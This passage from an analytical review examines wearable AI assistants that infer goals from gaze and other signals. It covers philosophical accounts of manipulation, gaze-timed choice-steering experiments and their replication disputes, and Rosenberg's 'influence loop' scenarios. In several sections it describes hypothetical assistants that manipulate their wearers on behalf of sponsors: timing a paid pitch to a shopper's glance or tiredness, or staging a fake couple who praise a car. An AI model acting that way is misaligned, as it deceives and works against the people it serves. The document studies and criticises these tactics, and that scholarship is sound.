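Estimates of mental effort could cause smaller but more frequent problems. *GazeMind* proposes holding back non-critical notifications while the wearer is concentrating. If the estimate is too high, a message the wearer wanted may arrive late, and if it is too low, the assistant interrupts at a bad moment. The paper also warns that employers could use such estimates to monitor workers, and argues that only the wearer should have access to them. Even a perfect estimate could mislead a manager, since an experienced worker may do a job well with little effort.

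The errors may also affect some people more than others. The effort study recruited only people who reported no vision disorders, and the museum study excluded anyone who wore glasses or contact lenses. Danry's team turned away people who couldn't wear contact lenses instead of their glasses. These restrictions help produce clean eye-tracking data, but they leave out many of the people most likely to buy a product worn as glasses. A system tested on the remaining volunteers could be much less accurate for someone with a squint or someone whose medication affects their pupils.

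A mistaken inference is more likely to last if the wearer doesn't find out about it. Readers in Danry's study could tell the assistant that they had understood a paragraph, and the conversation moved on. But if a company labels someone anxious or poor without telling them, they won't know to correct the label, and later systems that use it may treat the guess as fact.

Explanations give wearers only limited help in judging these inferences. The effort-estimating system gives a reason for each estimate, and the team tested these reasons by reversing one gaze feature at a time. When a reversal changed the estimate, the explanation named the right feature in 86% to 97% of cases. This is good evidence that the explanations reflect the data the model used, but a wearer who reads that their pupils were wider than usual still can't tell whether the cause was hard thinking or a dim room.

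## When anticipation becomes nudging or manipulation

Once an assistant has guessed something about a wearer, it can use the guess to help, persuade, nudge, manipulate or coerce them. "Help" describes a result (the wearer gets closer to something they want). The other four words describe methods, so an assistant can help someone by persuading or tricking them.

Rational persuasion means giving people reasons they can consider and reject. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, also count open offers as persuasion. A manager who wants staff to work late can argue that summer evenings bring in more customers, or offer overtime pay, and the staff still decide. Coercion leaves a person only one acceptable option, as when the manager threatens to sack anyone who goes home. An assistant would coerce its wearer if it threatened to report sugary purchases to an insurer that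 would then cancel the wearer's policy.

The word "nudge" comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Putting fruit in front of the cake in a cafeteria is a nudge because the cake is still there at the same price, but banning the cake or taxing it heavily is not. Their definition doesn't specify whether people notice the nudge or who benefits from it, so a nudge can be manipulative.

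Manipulation is the hardest of these to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists tactics that people ordinarily call manipulative, including exaggeration, guilt trips, nagging and making someone doubt their own judgement. Some rely on trickery and others on pressure, and philosophers disagree about what they have in common.

### Three accounts and their weak points

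Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The message itself can be visible. Smokers who see a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet can work out that health officials want them to quit. But if alcohol companies had bribed the officials to print the picture, hoping that smokers would start drinking instead, the influence would be hidden even though everyone saw the picture. Manipulation also tends to exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions and to target particular people, but neither is strictly necessary.

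One objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden is that a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, yet most people would call nagging manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply with two stories about someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In the first, friends openly tempt the drinker with martinis, and the drinker gives in. They say this isn't manipulation, because the drinker knew what the friends were doing and simply acted on a bad reason. In the second, friends secretly arrange for the drinker to come across articles about the calories in alcohol. They count this as manipulation, even though the drinker agrees that staying sober is better. The reply is consistent, but it means that an assistant could suggest the same biscuits forty times a day without manipulating anyone, provided it was open about what it was doing.

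*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) argues that manipulating someone means trying to make them fall short of ideals for belief, desire and emotion. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks they have most reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation. In one example, Jill is worried about layoffs at work, and Jack reminds her of them during an argument about whose family to visit, hoping that anxiety will make her give in. This is manipulative even if everything he says is true. Describing a famine vividly also works on the emotions, but it isn't manipulative if the aim is to make someone give the famine the weight it deserves.

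Noggle judges the ideals by the influencer's own beliefs, just as whether someone is lying depends on what they believe. The biggest difficulty for his account is that, as a result, an advertiser who sincerely believes that a cereal will transform people's lives, and plays on their emotions to sell it, doesn't count as manipulating them. Noggle accepts this, and compares the advertiser to someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat and so isn't lying.

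The difficulty is worse with software, which may have no view about what a wearer ought to think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an algorithm that tries many versions of an interface and keeps whichever sells most could settle on tactics that would count as manipulation if a person chose them. Some philosophers say such software manipulates only in a looser sense. Others would ask whether its designers took enough care to prevent those tactics. That seems the better test for a shopping assistant, because a company that rewards software for sales and never checks how it makes them is at fault even if nobody there meant to mislead anyone. Susser and colleagues have the same difficulty with software, since they too hold that manipulation must be intentional.

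Noggle revised his account in a 2025 book, arguing that manipulation works by inducing mistakes. He counts acting against one's own judgement as a mistake, which is meant to cover nagging and other pressure. Shlomo Cohen argued in a book the same year that no set of conditions covers every case of manipulation and that manipulation isn't typically bad. According to De Marco and Davies, in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, Noggle and Cohen were to debate this in a September 2026 issue, with replies from four others due in March 2027.

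*'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2016) examines nudges that change as data comes in, which Yeung calls hypernudges. A speed hump slows every vehicle in the same way, including ambulances. Google Maps, by contrast, suggests a route and, if the driver ignores it, immediately works out another from the car's new position and the traffic. A hypernudge adjusts a person's options in response to what that person does and to trends across the whole population. It also sends data back to the company, which can use it for other purposes. Yeung argues that one company can use hypernudges to steer millions of people for its own profit, and that asking for their consent doesn't solve the problem.

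Google Maps is also the best counterexample to the claim that hypernudges are always wrong, because drivers choose their own destination and are mostly glad of the directions. Hypernudging is a powerful method, and judging its use also requires asking whose goal it serves. Its link with ordinary nudging is contested. *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge* (Mills, 2022) examines the differences between the two and notes that behavioural scientists rarely use the term "hypernudge".

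### One shopper and two cereals

Suppose a shopper wearing eye-tracking glasses looks back and forth between two boxes of cereal, and the maker of one cereal pays the assistant's maker to promote it. In the table below, each of the first three rows changes one thing about what the assistant says or why it speaks. The last two rows keep the sponsored message and change only its timing. The verdicts come from applying each account's definitions to this case, which none of the accounts discusses.

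| What the assistant does | Hidden influence | Noggle's ideals | Hypernudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Answers a question about sugar | Acceptable | Acceptable | Hardly applies |
| (b) Volunteers the sugar content of both | Acceptable if the motive is clear | Acceptable | Applies, but with little to object to |
| (c) Mentions only the sponsor's brand | Manipulative unless it discloses the payment | Manipulative if it leaves out facts its designers think relevant | Applies, and serves the sponsor |
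| (d) Says the same, but waits until the shopper is tired | Manipulative unless it also discloses the timing | Worse, if the aim is to weaken the shopper's judgement | More worrying |
| (e) Says the same as the shopper looks at the sponsor's box | Manipulative unless it also discloses the timing | Worse, if the aim is to give the box undue weight | The clearest case |

Answering "Which has less sugar?" is harmless partly because the question has a right answer. If the shopper asked "Which should I get?", the assistant could steer them as much as a search engine can by ranking results. Yeung uses search engines as an example of this kind of influence.

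Volunteering the sugar content resembles a nutrition label, which Susser and colleagues consider acceptable because people understand why it is there. It would be different if an insurer were secretly paying the assistant to talk about sugar, as in the story of the friends and the calorie articles. Even a true, relevant fact can steer people, because a shopper who hears about sugar will probably think more about health and less about taste. But on Noggle's account, this isn't manipulation if the designers honestly believe sugar deserves the attention.

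The accounts lead to different conclusions when the assistant mentions only the sponsor's brand. Suppose it truthfully says that the cereal is high in fibre and adds that the manufacturer paid for the message. The shopper now knows why they are hearing it, so for Susser and colleagues the influence is no longer hidden. For Noggle, deliberately leaving out relevant information is a form of deception, so the disclosure doesn't excuse designers who know that the other cereal has just as much fibre and half the sugar. Noggle's view seems right for an assistant presented as the shopper's adviser, but too strict for a billboard, which nobody expects to mention competitors.

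Waiting until the shopper is tired adds a second hidden element, because someone who hears "this is an advert" still doesn't know why it came at that moment. The tactic depends on tired people being easier to sway. Some philosophers have supported this idea with "ego depletion", the theory that resisting temptation uses up willpower, but Martin Hagger and colleagues found almost no effect when they tested the theory in 2016 with more than 2,000 participants in 23 laboratories. Even if the tactic fails, Noggle would call it manipulative, because he judges the attempt. Susser and colleagues say that manipulation has occurred only if the influence affects the person's decision, though they also criticise practices that a reasonable person would expect to manipulate people. The assistant could instead use its estimate of tiredness to help the shopper, for example by holding back all adverts until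 they had rested.

Timing the message to the shopper's gaze is harder to judge. A museum guide who talks about the painting a visitor is looking at is being considerate, and an assistant that reads out the sugar content of whichever box is in view is doing much the same. The sponsored version differs because the assistant promotes only one of the boxes, and the shopper doesn't know that their gaze triggered the message. Whether it also exploits a weakness depends on whether such timing changes what people choose, as some experiments suggest it can.

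Yeung's concept fits this version best. Unlike a shelf display, the assistant can respond to a shopper's glance, record whether the shopper bought the box, and adjust the timing for the next shopper. Her concept is also useful when no person chose the tactic, because it describes how the system works without attributing beliefs to it.

### Suggestions that make themselves true

Suppose the shopper agrees to buy the sponsor's cereal. The assistant could record this as a correct guess about what the shopper wanted, but the shopper may have wanted the cereal only because the assistant suggested it.

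Let *p* be the probability that the wearer already has the goal, *a* the probability that they accept the suggestion if they do, and *b* the probability that they accept it if they don't. The acceptance rate is then:

pa + (1 − p)b

With invented numbers, and *a* fixed at 90%, the same acceptance rate can come from very different assistants:

| Assistant | Wearer already had the goal (p) | Accepts without having had it (b) | Acceptance rate | Accepted offers that matched an existing goal |
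|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good at guessing | 56% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Poor at guessing, persuasive | 20% | 40% | 50% | 36% |
| Poor at guessing, very persuasive | 20% | 60% | 66% | 27% |

A company that judged its assistant by acceptance rate would prefer the last one. If it then trained the software on the accepted offers, the software would predict that people who behave like this wearer want the sponsor's cereal.

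There is some evidence that suggestions can change what people think as well as what they accept. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Those people were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey also shifted towards it. The assistant did not infer goals or use sensors, but it suggested words for people's own writing, much as an assistant on glasses might suggest the wearer's next step.

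Researchers can avoid the problem if they know the right answer independently. *Augmenting Human Performance with an XR Agent Learning from Online Behavior* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for a headset game in which players shoot enemy spaceships and spare friendly ones. The assistant learned which ships mattered from players' shots and their brain activity at each fixation, then drew lines pointing towards likely targets. A player could shoot a ship only because a line pointed to it, and the assistant would then treat the shot as evidence that the line was right. The team could check whether the lines were right because the game has a record of which ships are enemies, but there is no such record of what a shopper wants for breakfast.

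An assistant's maker could still run two useful tests. It could withhold a random share of the suggestions and compare how often wearers buy the cereal with and without one. The difference would show how many purchases the suggestions caused, though some of the extra buyers may have wanted the cereal and forgotten it. The maker could also ask wearers to write a shopping list before leaving home, then compare the assistant's guesses with it. Shoppers sometimes change their minds in the shop, but the list would record what they wanted before the assistant suggested anything.

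### Choice blindness

Wearers' answers may be unreliable when they are asked afterwards whether a suggestion matched what they wanted. Experiments suggest this by demonstrating choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that they were given something they didn't choose.

In a 2005 study in *Science*, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked the participant why they had chosen it. Participants noticed about 13% of the switches at the time, and no more than 26% when the team included people who later said they had suspected something. Some participants justified their choice with details that only the rejected face had. One said they liked earrings, although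 the woman they had originally picked wasn't wearing any.

Hall, Johansson and colleagues then took the method to a supermarket in a 2010 study. They asked 180 shoppers to compare two jams and two teas, then secretly swapped the samples and asked the shoppers to taste or smell their favourite again and explain the choice. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed about half. In a later experiment with faces, people who had accepted a switched photograph became more likely to choose the face they had first rejected when they saw the pair again.

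A wearer who finds the wrong cereal in the basket might therefore sincerely explain why they wanted it, and might prefer it next time. This possibility weakens the evidence from user ratings. Participants rated the Satori assistant highly for reflecting what they intended, but they did so after following its guidance, which could have changed what they remembered intending.

These experiments don't show that an assistant can make people want whatever it suggests. The psychologists swapped items after people had chosen and didn't test suggestions made beforehand. The choices had few consequences, and participants had no reason to expect a trick. Some may have noticed a swap and been too polite to mention it. People also detected more swaps when they had unlimited time to look at the faces. Someone who has bought the same cereal every week for ten years would presumably notice if it were swapped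 for another.

Adopting a goal because someone suggested it isn't always bad. People take up hobbies that way. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay on how to design AI that doesn't manipulate people, argues that human goals are often unsettled, so it is hard to draw a principled line between advising people and manipulating them. For a shopper with no firm preference, a more useful test may be whether they would still be content with the purchase after learning why the assistant suggested it.

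### The cost of saying nothing

An assistant that spoke only when asked would avoid many of these problems, but it would also stay silent when a shopper with a nut allergy put a food containing nuts in the basket. The philosopher Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as one of two opposite vices, the other being a failure to offer helpful advice or to stop a drunk guest from driving home.

An assistant that stays silent also leaves the shopper to other influences. Supermarkets decide which cereals go at eye level, and manufacturers may pay for the best positions. Defenders of nudging often argue that deliberately choosing what goes at eye level can't be manipulative, because something has to go there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a crowded train, where passengers can't help bumping into one another but still aren't entitled to push a rival for a job out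 of the door. So the supermarket's influence doesn't excuse the sponsor's, though it does give the shopper a reason to want an assistant that acts in their interest.

Personal data can make such help better. Mills observes in *Personalized nudging* that a nudge aimed at everyone will push some people the wrong way, and that knowing their circumstances could prevent this. For example, advice to choose the low-sugar cereal suits most shoppers but could be wrong for someone trying to regain weight after an illness. A wearer can also ask for a nudge in advance. If someone who has decided to drink less coffee tells the assistant to speak up when they reach for the jar, the influence is open and serves their own plan.

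The headset game gives a rough idea of what anticipation can add. Players' hit rate rose by almost two targets a minute over a session with an assistant that used both their shots and their brain signals. When the enemies' appearance changed without warning, this assistant recovered 14.7 seconds faster than a version that learned from shots alone. Li, He and colleagues warn that hidden use of brain data could manipulate people, and argue that users need to understand what the system infers and when it will act.

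People with disabilities may have the most to gain. Some people with motor neurone disease can no longer speak or use their hands, so they type by looking at letters on a screen, one at a time. In 2024 Shanqing Cai and colleagues described a system in *Nature Communications* that lets such users enter a heavily abbreviated phrase and uses a language model to guess the full sentence. Two people with the disease who tried it typed 29% to 60% faster than with their usual method. Two people are too few to show how much others would benefit, but even the smaller gain could make it easier for someone who communicates this slowly to keep up with a conversation. Someone with memory loss might benefit from a prompt about the next step in making breakfast, and would not always know to ask for it.

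The same people may find it hardest to turn down a wrong guess. If correcting a sentence takes another minute of looking at letters, a tired user may accept one that is only close to what they meant. The effort of refusing raises *b* in the formula for acceptance, which the system's designers could mistake for better guessing. Offering fewer suggestions would slow these users down again, but making suggestions as easy to reject as to accept would let them keep the speed and still say what they mean.

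## Experiments that steer choices by tracking gaze

Timing a sponsored message to a shopper's glance helps the sponsor only if the timing changes what the shopper chooses. Psychologists have tested a version of this in the laboratory by tracking people's eyes as they choose between two options and using software to make them answer at a moment that should favour one. When people are torn, this seems to change a few choices in every hundred. The first reports of a larger effect depended heavily on which data the researchers excluded.

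### Why looking might matter

The experiments grew out of the idea that people compare two options by looking back and forth between them, and that the option they are looking at counts for more at that moment. *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice* (Krajbich, Armel and Rangel, 2010) turned this idea into the attentional drift-diffusion model. In the test of the model, 39 people rated 70 foods from −10 to 10, then made 100 choices between pairs of them while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Afterwards, each person ate the food they had picked in one of the trials.

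The model represents a decision as a running score, *V*, which starts at zero and changes every millisecond. With one option labelled the target and the other the alternative, the rule is:

Looking at the target: V(t) = V(t − 1) + d(T − θA) + ε(t)

Looking at the alternative: V(t) = V(t − 1) + d(θT − A) + ε(t)

Here *T* and *A* are what the target and the alternative are worth to the person, and *d* sets how fast evidence builds up. The discount *θ*, between 0 and 1, is the share of its value that an option keeps while the person is looking at the other one. *ε(t)* is random noise that changes every millisecond and has a standard deviation of *σ*. The person chooses the target if *V* reaches +1 and the alternative if it reaches −1.

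If *θ* were 1, it wouldn't matter where the person looked. Krajbich's team got the best fit to the group's choices with *d* at 0.0002, *σ* at 0.02 and *θ* at 0.3, so an option lost 70% of its value whenever people looked away from it. When the team fitted the model to each person separately, *θ* averaged 0.52 and was below 1 for 35 of the 39 people.

Suppose someone looks at the target for 750 milliseconds and at the alternative for 250. If the target is worth *v*, and noise is set aside, the score changes like this:

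| | Both worth *v* | Alternative worth 2*v* |
|---|---|---|
| 750 ms on the target | 750 × d(v − 0.3v) = +525dv | 750 × d(v − 0.6v) = +300dv |
| 250 ms on the alternative | 250 × d(0.3v − v) = −175dv | 250 × d(0.3v − 2v) = −425dv |
| Total | +350dv | −125dv |

If the two options have equal value, the person ends up leaning towards the target just because they looked at it for longer. If the alternative is worth twice as much, they lean towards the alternative, even though they spent three quarters of the time looking at the target. If the alternative is worth *k* times as much as the target, the total is (825 − 475k)dv, which reaches zero when *k* is about 1.74. With *θ* at 0.52, the average for individuals, the total reaches zero when *k* is about 1.38.

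Noise makes these results uncertain. If *v* is 5 and the barriers at +1 and −1 are ignored, the score will be above zero after one second about 71% of the time when the values are equal and 42% of the time when the alternative is worth double. If the person had divided that second evenly, the figures would be 50% and 15%. The extra looking therefore helps the target in both cases, but puts it ahead more often than not only when the values are fairly close. Strong preferences are also harder to override because someone who much prefers the alternative will often settle on it early, or never look at the target for as long as 750 milliseconds.

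The food choices fitted the model well. People usually picked the food they had looked at last, unless it was much worse than the other one. A brain-imaging study, *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex*, also found that gaze amplified signals that track accumulated value. But when people look wherever they like, they may look at a food because they already lean towards it. An experimenter has to intervene to find out whether gaze can be used to change a choice.

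### Interrupting at a chosen moment

In *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015) steered people's moral choices by tracking their gaze and controlling when they had to answer. Participants in London listened to 63 moral statements, such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable", mixed with 35 factual ones. After each statement, two answers appeared on a screen, such as "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". The software had already picked one at random as the target. Once the participant had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds in total and the alternative for at least 250, both answers disappeared and the participant had to choose. The answers disappeared after three seconds even if the participant hadn't looked at them for that long.

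The method needs only a running total of how long a person has looked at each side of the screen, without AI or any knowledge of the person's views. In the main experiment, 20 people chose the target in 58.2% of the trials in which their gaze triggered the prompt. In a repeat, 21 new people could answer before the prompt, and they did so 20.9% of the time. When their gaze triggered the prompt first, they chose the target 55.4% of the time.

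In interviews afterwards, nobody said they had noticed a connection between their eye movements and the prompts. People also didn't seem to be answering carelessly. In the repeat, they rated the importance of the moral questions at 4.9 out of 7 on average, and the ratings were about the same whether or not they chose the target.

Pärnamets and colleagues suggested that portable eyewear could be used to time interventions on shoppers. In a press release from Lund University, Petter Johansson, who had also worked on the choice-blindness experiments, said it was possible to track a person's decision-making and "steer it in a pre-determined direction". That description is strong, given that people still chose the other answer more than four times in ten when the method was used.

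### The trials that timed out

The 58.2% figure leaves out the 15.8% of trials in which people's gaze never triggered the prompt. In 2018 the psychologists Ben Newell and Mike Le Pelley objected that leaving these trials out could create the effect. A participant who already favours the alternative may barely glance at the target, so the trial times out and drops out of the results, whereas one who already favours the target is more likely to look at it long enough for the trial to count.

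Excluding trials that time out could make timing appear to have a sizeable influence on choices even if it had none. Suppose that people prefer the target in 50 of 100 trials and the alternative in the other 50. If 4 of the trials in which they prefer the target time out, and 20 of the others do, 76 trials remain, and people choose the target in 46 of them, or 60.5%.

Newell and Le Pelley ran their own version of the experiment and found that timing could bias some perceptual judgements, but its apparent effect on moral judgements disappeared when they counted every trial. However, Pärnamets's team had reported the same check in the original paper and still found an effect. With all trials included, people chose the target 53.8% of the time in the main experiment and 53.3% in the repeat, both statistically distinguishable from 50%. Including the timed-out trials lowered the main experiment's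 figure from 58.2% to 53.8%, which implies that people chose the target in only about 30% of those trials. The critics were therefore right that excluding them exaggerated the effect.

In *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*, Falandays and Spivey (2020) tried to reconcile the two results. Spivey had also co-written the original paper. The pair suspected that Newell and Le Pelley's participants, who came from a different population, held firmer views on some of the questions. They reworded the old questions, added new ones and tested them on students, keeping 36 that split opinion no more unevenly than 60–40. Another 56 students then answered these, along with 36 yes-or-no questions about facts and opinions that had not been screened this way.

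| Experiment | People | Target chosen, time-outs left out | Target chosen, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pärnamets and colleagues, main experiment | 20 | 58.2% | 53.8% |
| Pärnamets and colleagues, repeat | 21 | 55.4% | 53.3% |
| Falandays and Spivey, moral questions | 56 | 62.7% | 52.3% |
| Falandays and Spivey, yes-or-no questions | 56 | 65.7% | 49.0% |

The fall from 62.7% to 52.3% is easy to reconstruct. Of the trials with moral questions, 23.59% timed out, and in those people chose the target only 20.18% of the time. Combining them with the other trials gives:

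0.7641 × 62.67% + 0.2359 × 20.18% ≈ 52.6%

The published figure is slightly lower, probably because it averages the participants' individual percentages. With either figure, about four fifths of the apparent effect came from leaving out the time-outs.

The yes-or-no questions support the critics' case even more strongly. Almost two thirds of those trials timed out, presumably because people can tell what the other option is without studying the word "no". People chose the target in 65.7% of the remaining trials, the highest figure in the table, but there was no effect when all trials were counted.

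The strength of the evidence for the remaining 2.3-point effect on moral questions depends somewhat on the statistical test. A simple test of the participants' averages gave a p-value of 0.007. A mixed-effects analysis, which also allows for differences between questions, gave 0.087, and its estimate is compatible with values from 49.7% to 55.0%. The first was a test for an effect only in the expected direction, while the second was apparently a test for an effect in either direction, so the p-values aren't quite comparable. Halving the second to match would give about 0.04. These results are weak evidence for a small effect and don't rule one out.

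In *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface* (Falandays, Spevack and colleagues, 2021), a simulation based on the attentional drift-diffusion model produced a similar pattern. Simulated people chose the target 56.1% of the time when the answers were equally attractive and 52.0% when one was worth four times the other. Leaving out the time-outs raised these figures to 79.7% and 89.0%, which overstated the effect most where it was smallest. The prompt failed to trigger in 76% of the unequal trials, compared with 41% of the equal ones.

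### Tests that avoid the problem

Experimenters can avoid the time-outs by controlling what people see instead of waiting for them to look. *The Power of Attention* (Ghaffari and Fiedler, 2018) describes a study of 116 people that used the interruption method. Participants answered early in 38% of the trials and timed out in another 19%, which left 43% for the analysis. In a second study, with 100 people, the answers appeared and disappeared in a pattern copied from the eye movements of someone who had decided freely, and no trials had to be excluded.

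In the second study, the answer people saw last influenced their choice, but controlling what they saw changed only 1.19% of choices overall. Ghaffari and Fiedler attribute at most about 11% of the link between gaze and choice to such outside control, and the rest to people's preferences guiding their gaze. The influence appeared for moral questions but not for questions about helping other people, such as whether to carry a stranger's groceries.

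The critics have since found an effect themselves. In *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects*, Le Pelley and Newell (2026) asked people to choose between a sure number of points and a 50% chance of a larger number. The trigger times were again 750 and 250 milliseconds, but this time the analysis included every trial. In the second of two experiments, participants received real money for one randomly selected choice.

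Whenever a participant took the sure points, the next offer had fewer sure points and a bigger prize for the gamble. Choosing the gamble had the opposite effect. The changes shrank from ten points to one, so that after 36 choices the two options were about equally attractive to that person. Each participant did this twice, once with the prompts timed to favour the sure points and once with them timed to favour the gamble.

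When the timing favoured the sure points, people valued a guaranteed 100 points, on average, as much as a 50% chance of 283. When it favoured the gamble, they valued the 100 points as much as a 50% chance of 266. For a person with exactly those averages, timing would change the choice only if the prize was between 266 and 283. They would take the sure points if the prize was smaller and the gamble if it was larger, whenever the prompt came. Because the gamble had a 50% chance of winning, the timing was worth about half of that 17-point gap, or 8.5 points, when the sure option was 100.

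This evidence is better than that from the earlier experiments because it comes from 208 people (after exclusions) with money at stake, and from researchers who had doubted the effect on moral judgements. It is also consistent with the idea that timing sways choices between options that are almost equally attractive. In the first experiment, the difference became reliable only in the last nine of the 36 choices, as the offers approached the balance point. Wang and Liu similarly concluded that both expected return and gaze influenced people's decisions about risky investments.

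But in the new data, when gaze triggered the prompt, participants had looked at the target for about 766 milliseconds and the alternative for about 775, rather than the 750 and 250 used in the simple calculation. Someone might, for example, study the alternative first and then look at the target until the prompt appeared. The trigger therefore had little effect on which option people looked at for longer, but it meant they nearly always looked at the target last. If both options were equally valuable, the effects of almost equal looking times would cancel out in the model.

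Le Pelley and Newell suggest that people may keep gathering evidence for the last option they looked at, even after it has left the screen. They couldn't check this because they didn't record gaze after that point. Falandays and colleagues instead emphasise the possibility that a person's eyes follow a wavering preference, and the prompt arrives while it favours the option they are looking at. They imagine a diner who has given up veal on moral grounds but is still tempted by it. Her eyes move between the veal and the chicken, and the waiter happens to ask for her order just as they settle on the veal, but she might have ordered the chicken if he had asked a second or two later.

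Software can also influence choices without an eye tracker. In another experiment, Falandays and colleagues slowed the mouse cursor to 45% of its normal speed whenever people moved it away from a randomly chosen answer. This had a small but statistically significant effect on their choices, and the effect was similar on questions where opinion was less evenly split. Making an option slightly harder to reach may therefore influence people whom well-timed prompts would not affect.

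### From a forced choice to a shop

In all of these experiments, people chose between two options on a computer screen, and the computer controlled when time ran out. A shopper faces a shelf with dozens of cereals and has no such time limit. The closest an assistant could come to these conditions is to ask "Shall I add this one?" just as the shopper's eyes settle on the sponsor's box. The shopper can ignore the question, look at another box again, or leave without buying anything, so any advantage from the timing may last only a moment. A countdown or an offer that expired within seconds would make the situation more like the laboratory.

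The experiments also used better equipment than a shopper is likely to wear. Pärnamets's eye tracker had an average error of less than half a degree, and Le Pelley and Newell used a chin rest and placed the options more than 30 degrees apart. Neighbouring boxes on a shelf can be only a few degrees apart, so glasses that slipped down the nose would register the wrong box. Most smart glasses now on sale couldn't steer choices by tracking gaze because they don't track the wearer's eyes.

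A spoken conversation resembles these experiments less than shopping in a store does. If an assistant asks whether the wearer wants to cancel a subscription, "yes" and "no" aren't in two different places, so gaze doesn't show which one the wearer is considering. The assistant could still ask when the wearer is distracted or tired, but that is a different technique, and these results provide no evidence that it works. It could also argue for one of the answers, which may well influence the wearer more than any prompt.

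The laboratory software applied the same rule to every participant in a single session and never learned from the results. A commercial assistant could learn over several months which prompts each wearer responded to, but the wearer would also have months to get used to the prompts and start ignoring them.

Even a small effect could be valuable to a company with many customers. If wearers made a million purchases and were torn over a tenth of them, and the 2.3-point effect on moral questions applied fully to those choices, the sponsor would gain 2,300 sales. A wearer who was torn over 20 purchases a year would buy the sponsor's product because of the timing about once every two years, and would probably never know it.

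When the choice is between two similar cereals, that wearer loses very little. But people can be torn between options with very different consequences, like a smoker looking at a packet of cigarettes or the diner looking at the veal. A question at the wrong moment could lead them to break a resolution they care about. An assistant acting in the diner's interest could use the same data to delay its question until she looked at the chicken, although by some definitions that would also be manipulation unless she had asked for it.

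## The argument that sensing assistants will manipulate their users

The laboratory software that used people's gaze to time their answers followed one fixed rule and swayed only a few choices in a hundred. The augmented-reality researcher Louis Rosenberg expects an assistant that adapts to each person to sway people far more effectively. Rosenberg (2023) warned in *The Manipulation Problem* about chatbots that adjust their sales pitch during a conversation, and he later extended the warning to glasses and headsets.

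Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, compares a sensing assistant to a thermostat, which measures the temperature of a house, checks it against a target and switches the heater on or off. In Rosenberg's version, a sponsor sets the target, such as getting the wearer to buy a certain car. The system then runs an influence loop, in which it tries to influence the wearer, senses the reaction and adjusts its next attempt until it succeeds.

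His main example takes place in a coffeehouse. While a wearer looks away, the glasses add a lifelike couple to the next table. The wearer takes them for other customers and overhears them chatting and eventually mentioning how much they love their new car. If the wearer seems interested in the engine, they talk more about performance. If the wearer's attention fades when they get to the sound system, they drop the subject.

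In *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024), Cambridge AI ethicists Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn predict a market in data about what people intend to do. Advertisers already buy people's attention, and in this market they would also bid on guesses about what people will want. One example, quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2025), is an assistant that remembers someone felt overworked and offers to book a film they had discussed. According to a University of Cambridge statement, companies could buy people's intentions before they have made up their minds.

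Neither argument comes with numbered premises, but together they need five:

1. The assistant senses how the wearer reacts to what it says or shows.
2. It reads those reactions well enough to act on them.
3. Adapting to the reactions increases its influence.
4. Someone profits from that influence.
5. The wearer can't notice the influence, or can't resist it.

There is good evidence that chatbots can persuade people and that companies earn money from what people tell them. The claims about reading and exploiting bodily reactions rest mostly on extrapolation.

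### Premises 1 and 2: sensing and reading reactions

Any pair of camera glasses can sense some reactions. The microphone picks up the wearer's answer, and the camera records whether the wearer puts the cereal in the basket. Some headsets can sense much more. HP's Reverb G2 Omnicept has a heart-rate sensor and eye cameras that measure the pupils 120 times a second.

Rosenberg's scenario requires sensors and displays that most wearers don't have. He imagines the system tracking facial expressions, breathing and blood pressure, but a camera that points outwards can't see the wearer's face. Most smart glasses also couldn't display a convincing virtual couple at the next table. Rosenberg distinguishes glasses that annotate the view from devices that make virtual objects seem part of the room. His examples of the latter, which few people wear in coffeehouses, are the Vision Pro and the Quest 3.

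However, an influence loop can run on speech alone. In an opinion piece for VentureBeat, Rosenberg describes glasses, pendants and earbuds that detect resistance in casual conversation and change tactics to overcome it. The first premise is therefore established for what wearers say and do, and on some headsets for their eyes and pulse, but it is still a forecast for the full list of bodily reactions on ordinary glasses.

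The second premise is weaker. The best estimate of mental effort from gaze was right about 63% of the time for new people, and a reading assistant misclassified careful rereading as confusion. Even a perfect version of either system wouldn't detect that a wearer was about to give in to a sales pitch, which is closer to what the loop requires.

Misreading someone can also be worse than not trying. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested charity appeals written for the recipient, for a different sort of person, or for nobody in particular. In both of its studies, the mismatched appeals did worse than the generic ones. Suppose that a well-matched message gains *g* sales over a generic one, a mismatched message loses *l*, and the assistant matches correctly with probability *q*. Matching then pays when:

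qg > (1 − q)l

At 63% accuracy, the assistant has a net gain as long as the loss from a mismatch is less than 1.7 times the gain from a match, so even fairly poor readings could benefit it.

Rosenberg's comparison suggests a better reply, although he doesn't make it himself. A thermostat controls a house's temperature without understanding the weather. An assistant might likewise learn that mentioning a discount works better just after a wearer's pupils widen, without working out whether the wearer is excited or worried about the price. It would need only a reliable link between pupil widening and sales. But there may be no such link if the pupils usually widen because the shop's lighting has changed.

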